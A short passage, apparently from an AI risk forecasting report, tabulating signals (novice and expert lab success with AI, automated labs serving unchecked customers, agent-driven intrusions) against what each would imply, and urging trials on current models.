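| Novices with AI complete a linked laboratory project far more often than novices without it | Tacit knowledge gives less protection than the 2025 trial suggested |
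| Trained biologists with AI finish practical work much sooner or more often | Access limits and customer checks for experts become more urgent |
| Automated laboratories accept work from customers they haven't checked | A laboratory is no longer scarce |
| Agents improve for another year but successful intrusions don't increase | Attackers' time was not as scarce as it seemed in autumn 2026 |

Signs from real attacks may arrive late, as news of the Polish turbine and Fast16 did. Trials can give a warning before anybody is hurt, but only if researchers run them on current models and on the stages still marked unknown.
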